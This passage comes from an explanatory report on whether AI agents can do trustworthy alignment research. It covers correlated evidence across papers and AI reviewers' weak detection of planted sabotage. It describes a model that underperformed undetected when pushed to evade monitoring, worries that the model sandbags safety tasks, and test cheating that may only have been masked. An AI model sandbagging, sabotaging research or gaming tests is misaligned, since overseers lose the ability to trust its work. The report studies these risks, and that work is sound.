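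Their second argument is about combining results. Suppose agents write ten papers, each giving some evidence that the next model is not scheming. Together the papers are strong evidence if they are independent, but they may provide almost no evidence if all ten rely on the same wrong theory of how models behave.

Reassuring papers can be much weaker evidence if they might share a false assumption. Suppose the chance that a model is scheming is 20% before any studies, and that each paper's reassuring result is twice as likely if the model is safe. Ten independent papers would halve the odds ten times and reduce the chance to about 0.02%. But suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten papers share a false assumption, in which case a scheming model would be as likely as a safe one to produce the reassuring results. The chance of scheming is then about 2.5%, a hundred times higher, and more papers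 based on the same assumption could never bring it below 2.4%. In the detection model, the share b limits how much extra insiders help in the same way.

The agents in the Anthropic experiment often chose the same approach. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. For power seeking, 95% trained it on pairs of better and worse answers. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the dominant literature, which every agent had read. When they made agents propose more unusual methods, the results under the Petri audit were much better for power seeking but worse for sycophancy.

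Sharing results seemed to help the agents. When the team removed the forum where the agents read one another's findings, the share of the sycophancy gap they closed fell from 23.3% to 17.1%, though this was a single run. A company in a hurry would probably keep the forum, even though it makes the agents' results less independent.

Using a different company's model may not be enough to avoid shared mistakes. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of their two tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, they found nearly all of the same failures.

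Outsiders also can't solve the problem by asking for a short list of the most important papers because, as Bowkis and colleagues point out, they would have to trust whoever, or whatever, chose the list. The shared assumption might also be visible only when more than two papers are read together. Other sciences can discover such mistakes later by trial and error, but a company that deploys a misaligned model because of them may not get a second attempt.

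### Agents that might hold back on safety work

An agent that deliberately did poor alignment research would be a worse problem, and a company might not notice. *Safety overview* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could underperform on tests without getting caught when OpenAI staff pushed it to evade monitoring. This shows that Astra can underperform undetected when told to, but not that it does so on its own. OpenAI also found that Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than its predecessor.

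Transformer quotes Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, as "very worried" that Astra was underperforming or sabotaging its work on safety-related tasks it disliked. Williams sees the model's work, but he gave no measurement to support this opinion.

Even if tests showed that Astra did worse at safety research than at other research, the gap would be hard to interpret. Safety tasks tend to be less clearly defined, and companies have more ways to train a model on problems with clear scores, so an honest model could show the same gap. A fairer test would give the model pairs of tasks that need the same skills, with only one task in each pair obviously about safety.

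OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's cheating on one test, modelled on the Hugging Face incident, fell to zero. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research did not find this encouraging. He thought a sudden drop in a specific behaviour suggested that OpenAI had covered up particular symptoms without changing the drives behind them. Six days after releasing the model, OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to explain which tests it had built after training, and added that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability.

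The same objection applies to Anthropic's automated researchers, which trained away ten named behaviours. The hidden benchmarks and audits make it less likely that the agents had only learned to pass the tests, but those checks covered the same ten behaviours.

### AI reviewers for outsiders

Agents could also make outside checking faster and cheaper. Two of the three AI reviewing tools that Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents were free, and the third cost $60 per review. In the planted-error tests described earlier, AI systems did better than the BMJ's referees, though on different kinds of error. AI reviewers also raised many of the same objections to the agents' papers as the human experts did.

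The last result is weak evidence that the AI reviewers were accurate, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. The team says it cannot establish how accurate the reviewers were. One tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave that verdict too much weight. The other reviewers listed the most serious faults among many minor ones, and the agents treated them all as equally important. The agents responded to criticism by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but never rethought the research.

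AI reviewers also do badly at finding faults that were hidden on purpose. In Redwood Research's *Research sabotage in ML codebases*, researchers planted sabotage in the code of nine machine-learning projects. Neither leading models nor people working with their help caught it reliably. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did best among the models. Sabotage is harder to find than honest mistakes, but finding it is the relevant test if the agents doing the research might be misaligned.

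The hope that outsiders can use AI to check this work also depends on their having models as good as the company's. In late 2026 they did not, so a public model would have to find mistakes in the work of a more capable one. A company could lend outsiders its best model, but a reviewer built on the same model as the researcher would probably miss the same mistakes. A rival's model would probably be more independent, though perhaps weaker.

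Researchers could start measuring which errors different reviewers miss without access to a secret model. They could plant errors in alignment papers written by a public model, then give the papers to that model, a rival company's model and human specialists, and record what each missed. Bowkis and colleagues propose a similar exercise, in which one team uses an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers and another tries to find them with AI help. If the rival's model caught most of what the first model missed, outsiders could check a large share of a company's written research within days. They would still have to decide which objections mattered, which the agents in the NeurIPS experiment could not do even when given the right objections.
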